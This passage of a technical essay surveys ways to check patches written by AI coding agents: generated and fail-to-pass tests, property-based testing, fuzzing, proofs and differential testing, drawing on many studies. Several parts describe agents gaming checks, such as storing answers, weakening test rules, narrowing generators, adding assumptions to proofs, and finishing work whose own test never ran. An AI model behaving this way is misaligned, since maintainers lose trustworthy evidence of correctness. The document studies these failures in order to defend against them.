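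Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, trace much of the disagreement to the random sampling. For example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect one bug in a JavaScript compiler, so a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of them about 91% of the time. When nearly every suite finds the bug, even an excellent score can't correlate strongly with finding it.

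They therefore compared ways of choosing tests on 231 real bugs. Each method added one test at a time. One kept a test only if it raised coverage, and the other only if it caught another mutant. Both beat the same number of randomly chosen tests. Until no remaining test could raise coverage, choosing by coverage did at least as well as choosing by mutants. Using coverage first and then mutants worked best overall. A receiver can follow the same order by first adding tests for changed lines that no test runs, then looking at surviving mutants.

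Chen and colleagues note that Google's mutation testing works similarly. Guo and colleagues describe Meta's ACH system, which uses a language model to write tests and keeps those that detect planted faults. SWE-ABS similarly used tests written against deliberately wrong patches.

Coverage and mutation scores are less reliable for tests that a language model writes after reading the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each available in a buggy and a fixed version. When the models worked from the fixed version, those whose tests covered more branches also tended to find more bugs (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). The correlation was equally strong for raw mutation scores. Among suites written by the same model, however,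 the correlations were weak.

When the models wrote tests from the buggy version, coverage predicted almost nothing, even between models. In one case, a method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, but the buggy version returned "false" when Java stored them as different types, and the model's test required "false". A model that writes tests for an agent's patch is also working from buggy code whenever the patch is wrong, so 100% coverage from such tests is weak evidence that the patch is correct.

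### Writing a test that must fail on the old code

A better source for a new test is the issue. Someone, or a model that hasn't seen the patch, reads the report and writes a test for what it asks. The receiver then

1. runs the test on the unpatched program and discards it unless it fails,
2. checks that it failed because the program gave a wrong answer, and not because of a misspelled name or a missing package,
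3. runs it on the patched program, where it should pass.

Suppose the issue says that an empty page follows a full last page. A test that requires four pages for twenty items at five to a page fails on the original `paginate`, which returns 5, so the receiver keeps it. But the test passes on both the correct formula and the wrong multiples-of-5 patch. A test with nine items at three to a page also meets the requirement by failing on the original code, but only this test is useful here, because the multiples-of-5 patch fails it.

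The requirement also discards every test for regressions. The multiples-of-5 patch breaks on fifteen items at ten to a page, but a test for this case passes on the old code, so step 1 discards it. A receiver should keep such tests separately.

### Weak reviewers with generated tests

Guo and colleagues tested how much such checks help a reviewer model that is older or smaller than the agent. They used six reviewers, ranging from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4.1. Each could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain".

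First, they showed the reviewers the results of SWE-bench's official tests. GPT-4.1 and one other reviewer correctly judged all 122 held-out attempts by GPT-5.4. A reviewer could do this just by reading the test results, because the same tests define which patches count as correct. Some reviewers still made mistakes. Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the acceptable patches, often claiming that the tests had failed while quoting the line that showed they had passed. When a test settles whether a patch is correct, a script should read the result.

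A receiver has no official tests, so the researchers also built a procedure that works without them:

1. Reject a submission that changes no code.
2. Reject a patch if an automatic analysis of the code finds an error that the patch introduced.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test, and discard it unless it fails on the old code because the requested behavior is missing. If the patch then fails the test, reject it, and if it passes, accept it.
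4. Send everything else to the small Llama model, which votes five times.

The test writer saw both the issue and the patch, which could have led it to write tests that suited the patch. But in a trial on 32 Django attempts, the researchers found no test that passed on the agent's patch and failed on the reference. Tests did worse when the writer hadn't seen the patch.

On 121 of the held-out attempts, the procedure rejected 76% of the wrong ones but also 21 of the 32 acceptable ones (66%). On 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rejected 80% of the wrong ones and 67% of the acceptable ones.

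The first three steps decided only 36 of the 121 cases. About 15 of those were submissions with no changes, so the generated tests decided at most about 20. The Llama model had to judge the other 85, and it made 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. Better tooling didn't help much in the Django trial. Rerunning 18 failed tests in a faithful copy of each project's environment produced no new decisions, because the tests were faulty. Letting the model repair its tests raised the number of decisions only from 13 to 16 of the 32.

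Leaving out empty submissions, about 30% of the patches were correct. Patches that passed their generated test were also correct 30% of the time, so a pass added practically no information. Patches that failed were wrong 82% of the time, compared with about 70% overall. These rates are imprecise because there were so few cases, but the weakness of a pass fits the `paginate` example with twenty items. In one Django task, the generated test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's patch, but it covered only part of what the issue required, and the official tests rejected the patch.

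### Tests written by the agent itself

Agents often add their own test to a patch. The receiver should run it on both the old and the new code, because the agent may not have managed to run it. In one of Guo and colleagues' cases, Django was supposed to reject any value other than true or false for a search option. GPT-5.4 wrote a check that accepts any value in `(True, False)`. Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the check also accepts 1.

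The agent's own test tried exactly that number and required an error, so it would have failed on the patch. The agent attempted to run it, but the testing tool found no tests to run, and the agent finished anyway. A receiver who only read the diff would have seen a sensible check accompanied by a relevant test. (The agent's test has the same name as the official one, which it wasn't shown, so the model may have remembered Django's fix from its training data.)

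An agent's tests are less useful when the agent has misunderstood the request. For example, an agent that thinks every page holds five items might submit the multiples-of-5 patch with tests for fifteen and twenty items at five to a page. Both tests fail on the old code and pass on the new, so they look like proper evidence. Guo and colleagues cite 2026 research that found tests written during an agent's run can be weak or check nothing useful, and other work on the risk that they share the agent's blind spots. The Java experiment shows how this happens, since a model working from faulty code tends to treat the faulty behavior as intended.

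These tests can still show the receiver what the agent thought it was asked to do. For example, if every test uses a page size of 5, the receiver can ask why, which takes less time than working through the arithmetic in the patch. Independent evidence requires a test whose author didn't write the patch, preferably with expected values taken from the issue.

### Tests that reject valid fixes

Any test added to catch more wrong patches may also reject some correct ones. For example, one version of `paginate` gives an empty list one page by using `max(1, (total + size - 1) // size)`. A mutant that changes `max(1, ...)` to `max(0, ...)` passes all three tests in the table. Only a test that expects one page for an empty list would catch it, and that test would also reject the standard formula. If nobody has decided what an empty list should show, it is better to leave that mutant uncaught.

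Generated tests can contain the same mistake without anyone noticing. For another Django task, the test that Guo and colleagues' procedure generated required more than the issue asked for, and it failed on both the agent's patch and the reference patch. Running a test on the reference patch exposes this kind of fault, but a receiver has no reference patch.

When a patch fails a newly written test, the receiver should compare the test's expected answer with the issue before rejecting the patch. If the issue doesn't call for that answer, the test needs changing, or the maintainers need to decide what they want.

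## Property-based testing and fuzzing of a submitted patch

Every test so far required someone to pick an input and work out the right answer. The two tests for `paginate` missed the multiples-of-5 patch because both used a page size of 5. With a property-based test, the tester writes a rule that every correct output must satisfy, and the computer picks the inputs.

### A rule, a generator and a check

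For `paginate`, the pages must have room for all the items, and the last page must not be empty. So `total` must be at most `pages × size` and more than `(pages − 1) × size`. Here is the test in Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing:

```python
@given(total=st.integers(1, 100), size=st.integers(1, 20))
def test_page_count(total, size):
    pages = paginate(total, size)
    assert (pages - 1) * size < total <= pages * size
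```

The first line is the generator, which draws totals from 1 to 100 and page sizes from 1 to 20. The last line checks the rule against each result, so nobody has to work out the right page count for any particular input.

When an input fails, Hypothesis shrinks it by trying simpler inputs until it finds a small one that still fails. Suppose the multiples-of-5 patch first fails on 84 items at seven to a page, where it returns 13 pages instead of 12. The smallest failing case is one item at one to a page, where the patch's answer of 2 pages is obviously wrong. But the original code makes the same mistake on that input, so this case doesn't show what is wrong with the patch. Five items at two to a page is more revealing, because the patch returns 2 pages and leaves out the fifth item.

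The test needs to check both halves of the rule. If it checked only that every item has a place, the original code would pass on every input, since an extra page never leaves an item out. If it checked only that the last page isn't empty, a patch that deletes the `+ 1` would pass.

The generator starts at 1 because the maintainers haven't decided what an empty list should show. With a total of 0, the inequality holds only for 0 pages, so testing that case would reject the version written for the search screen before the maintainers had decided.

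### What a run without failures shows

The generator can produce 2,000 combinations of total and page size. The multiples-of-5 patch is wrong on 556 of them (27.8%), including 301 that the original code got right. The original code is wrong on 354, so the patch made the code worse over this range. For each mistake, the table gives the chance that uniformly random inputs all miss it.

| Version of `paginate` | Wrong on | Missed by 10 inputs | Missed by 100 inputs |
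|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 354 of 2,000 | 14% | almost never |
| Stored answer for 10 items, size 5 | 353 of 2,000 | 14% | almost never |
| Multiples-of-5 patch | 556 of 2,000 | 4% | almost never |
| A patch wrong on a single combination | 1 of 2,000 | 99.5% | 95% |

An agent can't store answers for inputs it can't predict, so showing it a property-based test is less risky than showing it an ordinary one. The receiver should still run an original copy of the test, since the agent could weaken the test's rule or narrow its input generator.

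The last row shows the limits of random testing. In general, if a patch fails on a share f of inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs all pass is

```
(1 − f)^n
```

If a patch fails on a fraction f of inputs, its chance of passing n random tests falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n random passes and no failures, a receiver can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 passes and 0.3% after 1,000. If an agent submits 20 patches that each fail on 3% of inputs, on average about one will pass a test of 100 inputs.

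The bound applies only to inputs drawn the way the generator draws them. If the generator always uses a page size of 5, the multiples-of-5 patch passes a million inputs. The bound then puts its failure rate below 3 in a million, but only for pages of five items. Hypothesis also tries boundary values on purpose instead of sampling evenly, so 3/n is only a rough guide to its results. Code deliberately written to fail on one rare input can easily pass random testing.

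With a range this small, a test can run all 2,000 combinations instead of sampling them. This takes a fraction of a second and finds even the single failure in the last row.

### Rules written by language models

Thinking of good rules has long been the main obstacle to property-based testing, and language models can now do much of that work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.1 to test 100 Python packages. For each package, the agent read the code and documentation, wrote and ran Hypothesis tests, and reported the failures it classified as real bugs.

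The agent filed 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50, drawn from the 80% that the model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. One of the bugs resembles those in `paginate`. A function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks, but it returned the first chunk over and over. The agent checked that putting the chunks back together gave the original dictionary. The maintainers merged a fix.

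Some false alarms came from intentions that weren't written in the code. The web library `requests` has a class, `LookupDict`, built on Python's standard dictionary. The agent tested whether it behaves like a dictionary and found that it doesn't, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to.

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the rest are pending. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, and maintainers have fixed 23 of the 65 new ones.

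The rejection rate is low partly because the researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. In a separate random sample of 30 unscreened failures, only 9 were real bugs. A failed property therefore needs the same checking as any other generated test before a receiver rejects a patch over it.

Models also write generators that are too narrow. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka et al., 2025) examined 16 solutions supplied with the HumanEval benchmark that fail on unusual inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote property-based tests and ordinary tests for each solution. Each kind of test caught 11 of the 16 faulty solutions, and together they caught 13.

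The property-based tests exposed a Fibonacci function that was too slow for large inputs, because they went up to 100 while the ordinary tests stopped at 35. In another problem, where a function's result depends on whether a number is prime, the bug affected only zero and negative numbers. The property-based tests missed it because every generator started at 1, while the ordinary tests found it by trying 0, −1 and −7. Sixteen problems are too few to rank the two methods, but they show that a run with no failures means little until someone has checked the generator's limits.

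*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bugs models miss, which isn't possible in real software because nobody knows all the bugs. The benchmark has 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. The libraries' own tests miss all of them, as they would miss an overfitting patch, and the models had to find them from the documentation. When told to use Hypothesis, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs, depending on the model.

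Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models, found 39% of the bugs when asked only to write a test that fails, because it usually stopped after the first one. It found 81% when the prompt told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented behavior.

Jing and colleagues also examined a sample of the misses. In 31%, the generator's range didn't include the values that trigger the bug. In another 31%, the model had set Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have failed. In `paginate`, an agent that assumes every page holds five items might discard all other page sizes as invalid.

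### Running such tests on agents' patches

The studies above tested released software or planted bugs. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) instead uses property-based tests to accept or reject patches from coding agents. The system reads the issue and the unpatched program, then writes a generator for inputs that trigger the bug and a description of the wrong result. It checks that every generated input triggers the bug in the unpatched program. This extends the fail-to-pass test from one input to a family of inputs.

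In one SymPy issue, a user couldn't get a numerical value for a composition of two functions, such as f(g(2)). The system's test tries f(g(x)) for a range of whole numbers x, so a patch that handles only the number in the issue would fail.

Its tests rejected 123% more incorrect patches than the best competing method. Kang and colleagues report that 85.7% of the input descriptions and 79.0% of the output descriptions were accurate. Because about a fifth of the output descriptions were wrong, some of these tests could reject a correct patch.

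For `paginate`, the equivalent generator would pick a page size and a number of full pages, then multiply them to get the total. The multiples-of-5 patch is wrong on 255 of the 354 such inputs (72%) in the range used earlier, so a few tries would expose it. But this test, like any that has to fail on the old code, can't catch the patch's 301 regressions, so a receiver also needs the broader test.

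FixCheck, an earlier tool, combines random testing with a language model to find inputs that expose incorrect patches. According to *PAGENT* (2025), it found faults in 62% of incorrect patches.

### Where the rules come from and who should write them

Rules can come from the issue, the documentation, the code or general facts about the task, for example that decoding an encoded message should return the original. The right answers can also come from another version of the program, as the next section explains. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the agent's tests checked a rule stated in the documentation, and 14% checked one stated in the code.

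Taking a test's rule from the patch being tested is risky. A model that reads the multiples-of-5 patch could conclude that lists whose length is a multiple of 5 should get `total // size` pages, and write a test that the patch always passes.

*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One tester agent wrote its rules from the requirements before opening the code. It then read the code only to find inputs that might break the rules, and could refine the rules as it went. A second tester agent worked from the code alone.

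Together the two methods found 169 candidate bugs. Both found 70 of them, the requirements-first method alone found 56, and the code-only method alone found 43. The requirements-first agent wrote 566 tests and the code-only agent wrote 1,384. The bugs that only the requirements-first agent found were mostly wrong calculations and mishandled states, while about half of those that only the code-only agent found involved malformed or out-of-range inputs. Because these applications have no list of known bugs, another copy of the same model decided which failures were real. The researchers checked a sample of 25 by hand.

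Both agents had the library's documentation when tested on Jing and colleagues' planted bugs, and their results were much closer, at 88% and 85%. This fits the idea that written intentions made the difference, though Shukla and colleagues note that the two agents' prompts and workflows also differ.

As with other tests, the agent that wrote the patch shouldn't write the rules. But Guo and colleagues' test writer did worse when it couldn't see the patch at all. Putting the rules first and the code second, as Shukla and colleagues did, avoids most of both problems. A maintainer should also read the rules. For `paginate`, that means reading one line, which is easier than judging what a patch does on every input.

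Some code has no rule that is easy to state. Jing and colleagues excluded faults in how a screen is drawn and faults that depend on the contents of a database or the order in which network messages arrive. A generator can't settle matters of judgment, such as whether search results are useful or an error message is clear.

In other cases the rule is clear, but the program's output doesn't show whether the program followed it. The job scheduler cronie reads a file in which some lines are settings and others are jobs. The manual defines which is which, but cronie never reports how it read a line. One of the tests in Naziri and colleagues' study checked this using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings, which the model had to have information about to write the test. The test wrote 1,000 settings and then the line in question, so cronie gave an error only if it read that line as another setting.

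Even without a full rule for correct output, a tester can sometimes compare two runs of the same program. For example, a prompt sent to a language model server has no single right answer, but the answer shouldn't change because the server is handling other requests at the same time.

### Fuzzing

If the only rule is that the program must not crash or hang, the receiver can test it with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzing is most useful for programs that read complicated files or messages from untrusted sources.

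Purely random data rarely gets far into such a program. Suppose it rejects any file that doesn't begin with three particular bytes. A random file has about a 1 in 17 million chance of being accepted. Coverage-guided fuzzing deals with this by recording which branches of the program each input reaches. The fuzzer

1. starts from a few sample inputs,
2. makes a random change to one of them,
3. runs the program on the result and records the branches it took,
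4. keeps the changed input for further changes if it reached a branch that no earlier input had.

If the program checks the three bytes one at a time, a file with the right first byte reaches a new branch. The fuzzer keeps that file and only has to find the second byte next, then the third.

A C program that reads past the end of an array may keep running with whatever happens to be in memory there instead of crashing. Tools called sanitizers add checks that stop the running program and report the error when it misuses memory.

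Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, used fuzzing to judge security patches that 11 agents wrote for 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The agents had the crash report and the input that caused the crash. To test each patch, the researchers generated related inputs that also crashed the unpatched program, and harmless inputs that did not. They also compared the patched program's output on the harmless inputs with its output under a reference patch.

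| Check | Average share passed |
|---|---|
| The original input no longer causes a crash | 83.1% |
| None of the related inputs causes a crash | about 66% |
| No new memory errors on harmless inputs | 95.7% |
| Same output as the reference on harmless inputs | 75.5% |
| The project's own unit tests still pass | 79.9% |
| All of these | 45.3% |

A fuzzer that started from the original crash and stayed close to its path found a median of 33 additional crashing inputs per vulnerability in ten minutes, while ordinary fuzzing for new coverage found 4. Someone checking a security patch should therefore start the fuzzer from the input in the bug report.

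The middle rows show that the absence of a crash is weak evidence that a patch's output is correct. On harmless inputs, only about 4% of the patches caused a new memory error, but about a quarter changed the output. When Shen and colleagues dropped the output comparison and kept the other checks, the share of patches that appeared to solve the task rose by 8.1 percentage points.

One agent's patch for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, guarded against a crash without fixing its cause. The compiler sometimes failed to pack a long list of arguments into an array, and the interpreter then read a plain value as if it were one. The agent added a check at the point of the crash that the value was an array. But if the first argument happened to be an array, the check passed and the program silently used that argument as the whole list. Similar operations elsewhere still crashed.

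Only 24 of Naziri and colleagues' 180 bug reports concerned crashes, hangs or uncaught errors, and the rest concerned wrong results. Existing fuzzers for the compilers and PostgreSQL reached more of the code than the agent's tests did, so the researchers suggest combining the two approaches, with fuzzers supplying the inputs and language models supplying the rules to check.

Fuzzing alone would not help with `paginate`, because none of the versions crashes on a positive total and page size. A fuzzer would not report a failure in the multiples-of-5 patch on such inputs, however long it ran.

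### Proof

Kang and colleagues describe property-based tests as a middle ground between ordinary tests and formal methods, which demand specialized mathematical knowledge. A passing property-based test shows that the property held for the inputs tried, whereas a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions. A proof usually shows that if the inputs meet some condition before the code runs, and the code finishes, the result meets another condition.

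For the correct formula, the proof is short. Let p be the result of `(total + size - 1) // size`. Because `//` rounds down,

```
p × size ≤ total + size − 1 < (p + 1) × size
```

The left half gives (p − 1) × size ≤ total − 1, so (p − 1) × size is less than `total`. The right half gives total < p × size + 1, so `total` is at most p × size. This proves both halves of the rule for every positive page size and every whole-number total, which no run of the property-based test could do. If the proof is machine-checked, a program confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the person or agent that wrote the proof.

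The same check would reject any attempted proof for the multiples-of-5 patch, however often the agent retried or reworded it. But the agent could change the statement it proves by adding the assumption that the page size is 5, and the wrong patch would then have a valid proof. A receiver who accepts a proof therefore has to read the statement, including its assumptions, but can skip the steps.

The rule itself may also be wrong. The proof holds for a total of 0, where the formula gives 0 pages, but the search screen would still be broken. The proof also covers only this one function, so the page might show the wrong items even with the right page count.

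Finally, the proof applies to integers of unlimited size, as in Python. In Java, an int can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a sum that goes over wraps around to a negative number. Translated to Java, the same formula returns a negative number of pages for 2,147,483,647 items at ten to a page.

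## Comparing a patch's behaviour with another version of the program

When nobody can write a useful rule for a property-based test, a receiver can usually compare the patched program with another version, even if that is only the one from before the patch. In differential testing, the tester runs both versions on the same inputs and investigates every difference between their outputs, without having to work out the right answers in advance.

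### Testing compilers against each other

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how Digital, a computer maker, used the method on C compilers. McKeeman's team generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If one compiler's output differed from the others', that compiler might have a bug. The generated programs were often 500 to 600 lines long, so a tool shrank each one to a few lines that still produced the difference. The shrinking could take 10,000 compilations but needed no human effort.

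The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments, so two compilers can produce different results and both be right. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, avoided this problem by building Csmith, which generates only programs with a single correct result under the standard. In three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. When they compared three or more compilers, they could usually treat the majority's output as correct. A receiver who has only two versions has no majority to rely on, so if the outputs differ, someone has to decide which is right.

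### The old code against the patched code

A correct patch to `paginate` should lower the result by one when the page size divides the total, and change nothing else:

```python
def check_change(total, size):
    old = total // size + 1
    expected = old - 1 if total % size == 0 else old
    assert paginate(total, size) == expected
```

Here is how three patches change the original's results on the 2,000 combinations from the previous section:

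| Patch | Results changed | Wanted changes | Unwanted changes | Wanted changes missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 354 | 354 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiples of 5 | 400 | 99 | 301 | 255 |
| Stored answer for 10 items, size 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 353 |

One of the 301 unwanted changes occurs with ten items at four to a page, where the answer should stay at 3 but the multiples-of-5 patch lowers it to 2. One of the 255 missing changes occurs with nine items at three to a page, where the answer should drop to 3 but stays at 4. A list of differences would include the first case but not the second, because the old and new results in the second are the same. So the receiver also has to pick inputs where the request calls for a change and check that the result did change. A receiver who looked only for unwanted changes would accept the stored-answer patch, which has none.

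Comparing versions can catch regressions that a real project's tests miss. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes a pull request to SciPy, a scientific computing library, that was meant to let one function accept more kinds of array. The patch also changed the function's result for one list of whole numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The developers merged it without noticing, then later confirmed the bug and fixed it. Pradel's tool, Testora, found the bug by having a language model write short programs that call the changed code and print the results, then running them on the old and new versions. Testora found 19 such regressions across four Python projects.

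The comparison is of little use if the inputs never reach the changed code, which often sits in internal functions that users don't call directly. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, therefore trace the calls backward from the changed function to a public one and show the model how to call that. Their tool then gives the model a list of the added and removed lines that no test has run, and prompts it for more tests. Including removed lines matters when a patch deletes a safety check, as some patches from early repair tools did, because only an input that ran the deleted check can show the difference.

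DiffTestGen found a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. On 439 of them, it found differences in 350, compared with 251 for Testora using the same model. Even when Testora wrote more than four times as many tests as DiffTestGen, it found differences in only 277. Most of the pull requests in which no tool found a difference were changes such as refactoring, which are not expected to change behaviour. If the tests find no difference, the patch may not have changed the program's behaviour, or the tests may never have reached the change. The receiver can tell which by checking whether the tests ran the changed lines.

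### A port against the original

A patch that only translates a program into another language shouldn't change the program's behavior, so every difference is a mistake. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes such a port in detail. Kling founded Ladybird, a web browser written mostly in C++. He used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. That part reads a web page's scripts and turns them into bytecode, the instructions that the engine runs.

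Kling required the Rust version to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ version. This is stricter than requiring scripts to give the same results, but easier to apply, because nobody has to judge whether a difference matters. The comparison also catches a mistake even when the script that triggers it never displays a wrong result. The two versions matched on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script, which added inputs that nobody had chosen as tests.

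Kling reports no regressions in about 25,000 lines of Rust, and says the port took two weeks instead of the several months he would have needed by hand. Besides the comparison, he guarded against errors by deciding what to port and in what order, steering the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and having other models look for mistakes.

To match the C++ version exactly, the Rust code had to copy internal details such as how it assigns registers, and Kling acknowledges that a Rust programmer wouldn't normally write it this way. An exact port would also reproduce any bug in the original. For example, an exact port of the unpatched `paginate` returns 3 for ten items at five to a page, and a port that returns the correct 2 fails the comparison. Anyone porting the function should match the old behavior first and fix the bug in a separate patch.

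Exact matching also stops being possible once the design changes. In March 2026, Ladybird (2026) announced that it had rewritten its regular-expression engine, which searches text for patterns, in Rust. The new engine was designed to produce different, faster instructions, so the team couldn't require identical ones and relied instead on test suites borrowed from V8 and WebKit, the engines behind Chrome and Safari. The same month, the team deleted the old C++ compiler code, about 20,000 lines, so it could no longer run both versions together. Developers can still compare a patched Rust compiler with the version before the patch, and Ladybird (2026) reports that test262 has run on every pull request since February.

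### The patch against a second solution

A receiver can also compare the patch with another solution to the same request. PatchDiff compared patches with the benchmark's reference patches, but Wang and colleagues couldn't decide which patch was right for most of the differences they examined. A receiver without a reference patch can have a second agent work from the same issue, then compare the two results.

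Agreement between two patches for the same task is good evidence that they are correct only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If wrong patches never made the same mistake, any two patches that agreed would both be correct.

Now suppose that when one patch is wrong, the other makes the same mistake half the time and is correct the other half. Then both patches are correct in 155 pairs, they disagree in 30, and they share a mistake in 15. Of the 170 pairs that agree, 9% are wrong. Accepting only the pairs that agree therefore lowers the error rate from 15% to 9%, but someone has to look into the 30 disagreements.

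Evidence is mixed on how often separately written programs share mistakes. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suspect this is because compilers differ so much internally. But they note that Knight and Leveson found a substantial number of related errors in an experiment where programmers at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Two patches written from the same issue seem closer to the second case, and even more likely to share mistakes if one model wrote both. Both could contain the same mistake, such as `total % 5`, and the comparison would show no differences.

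Writing the second version with a different model, or with one given only the issue and not the first patch, should reduce the overlap in mistakes. Neither approach removes mistakes that come from the issue itself. If the bug report leaves out something important, both agents lack that information.

### Output that varies and code with side effects

Some programs give different output each time they run, because of timestamps, random numbers or the order in which parallel tasks finish. For *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 engineers at Google, where hundreds of teams use differential testing. One engineer compared a program with itself, and the results still indicated "a significant regression". Before comparing a patched program with the old version, a receiver should run the old version twice and note which outputs vary.

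Both tools for pull requests rerun their tests for this reason. DiffTestGen discards a test if its result changes when rerun on either version. This removes noise but could also hide a real bug. If a patch makes a previously reliable function return random answers, the test results will vary on the new version, and DiffTestGen will discard the test. It is safer to discard a test only when the old version's output varies.

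Rounding is another way to remove noise, and McKeeman's team printed only a few significant digits for this reason. Pradel describes another SciPy pull request that was meant to make a function more precise. One result changed from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438, and rounding to ten digits would have hidden the change.

Code that changes things outside itself is harder to compare. If both versions charge a credit card, the customer pays twice, and if both write to the same database, the second version starts from data that the first has changed. GitHub's Scientist, a library for replacing critical code, runs the old and new code together in the live system. According to InfoQ (2016), it logs any mismatch while the old code keeps the system working correctly. But its developer warned against using it on code with side effects, according to CIO's *GitHub’s Scientist puts Ruby rewrites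 to the test*. For such code, a receiver can give each version its own copy of the database and replace outside services with recorded responses. The comparison then misses any bug that appears only with the real services.

The method can be slow even without such complications. More than half of the Google engineers complained about how long their comparisons took, and most ran them on a thousand or more records.

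### Finding the unwanted differences

Most patches are supposed to change something, so most differences are harmless. Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand and 139 of them were intended, so a receiver who rejected a patch for any difference would be wrong about 85% of the time. Gulzar and colleagues warn that when a change affects every output, the one difference caused by a bug is easy to overlook.

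Testora uses a language model to classify the differences, asking the model whether each one is noteworthy, whether it could be random, whether the test uses only public functions and valid inputs, and whether the new result fits what the developer intended. With GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, it caught about 15 of the 25 unintended differences in the labelled set (60%) and raised about 11 false alarms, so 58% of the differences it flagged were unintended. When Hu and colleagues applied the same classifier to 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found differences, it flagged seven, and five of those contained regressions.

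Testora reads the pull request's title, description and commit messages to decide what the developer intended. An agent that writes a patch usually writes those too. If the description of the multiples-of-5 patch says that totals divisible by 5 no longer get an extra page, the wrong answer for ten items at four to a page looks intended. The receiver should have the classifier compare the differences with the issue instead of the agent's account of the patch.

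A receiver can also make the sorting easier by asking the agent to put any cleanup in a separate patch from the change in behavior. The cleanup patch should then produce no differences, as with a port, and a person has to judge only the differences from the patch that changes behavior.

### Using the differences as a summary

Once the receiver has removed the noise, the remaining differences describe what the patch does, and a reviewer can check them without following the code. Here is a short summary of the multiples-of-5 patch:

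| Items, page size | Before | After | What the issue asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10, 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 9, 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | Not stated |

A reader doesn't need to know Python to see from the second row that the patch loses a page. The totals in all 400 changed results are multiples of 5, which reveals the mistake in the code. With the formula, every changed total is a multiple of its page size, as the issue requires.

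The raw results are usually too repetitive to hand to a reviewer. When DiffTestGen found differences in a pull request, it produced about 12 tests that showed them, and several tests often exposed the same difference. The summary should group tests by the difference they expose and give one small example of each. Testora shortens its examples by deleting lines from the end of a test as long as the outputs still differ.

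A summary can also reveal improvements that nobody asked for. Pradel found 11 pull requests that fixed a bug by accident, including one described as a "minor refactor". Maintainers may want to mention such a fix in the release notes and find out why an agent's patch changed something outside the request.

### An empty list before and after

The issue settles the answer for every row of the table except the last. The `check_change` test would accept the formula's change from 1 page to 0, because 0 is a multiple of every page size. But the user complained about an empty page after a full last page, and an empty list has no full page, so by that reading the result should stay at 1.

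Comparing the formula with a second solution wouldn't settle whether it is correct either. If the second agent wrote `max(1, (total + size - 1) // size)`, the two patches would agree on every positive total and differ only on empty lists. Both fix the reported bug, and a classifier would have to guess which behavior was intended.

Only the project's maintainers can decide whether an empty list should have a page. The project's two tests don't cover this case, but the comparison brings it to their attention before the patch is merged.

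## What maintainers reject in patches that pass the tests

Maintainers also reject patches whose behavior nobody disputes. Suppose the project that contains `paginate` already has a helper function, `ceil_div`, that divides and rounds up, and a dozen files call it. A patch that writes out `(total + size - 1) // size` instead gives the same result, so comparing outputs can't distinguish it from one that calls the helper. A maintainer who reads the diff would probably ask for the helper, to avoid maintaining the same calculation in two places.

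### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published an experiment on how often maintainers would merge patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Four active maintainers reviewed them, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

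The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issues were open. The researchers didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and had to give a main reason for any rejection. Apart from a small side check, they saw only patches that had passed the tests. The researchers counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

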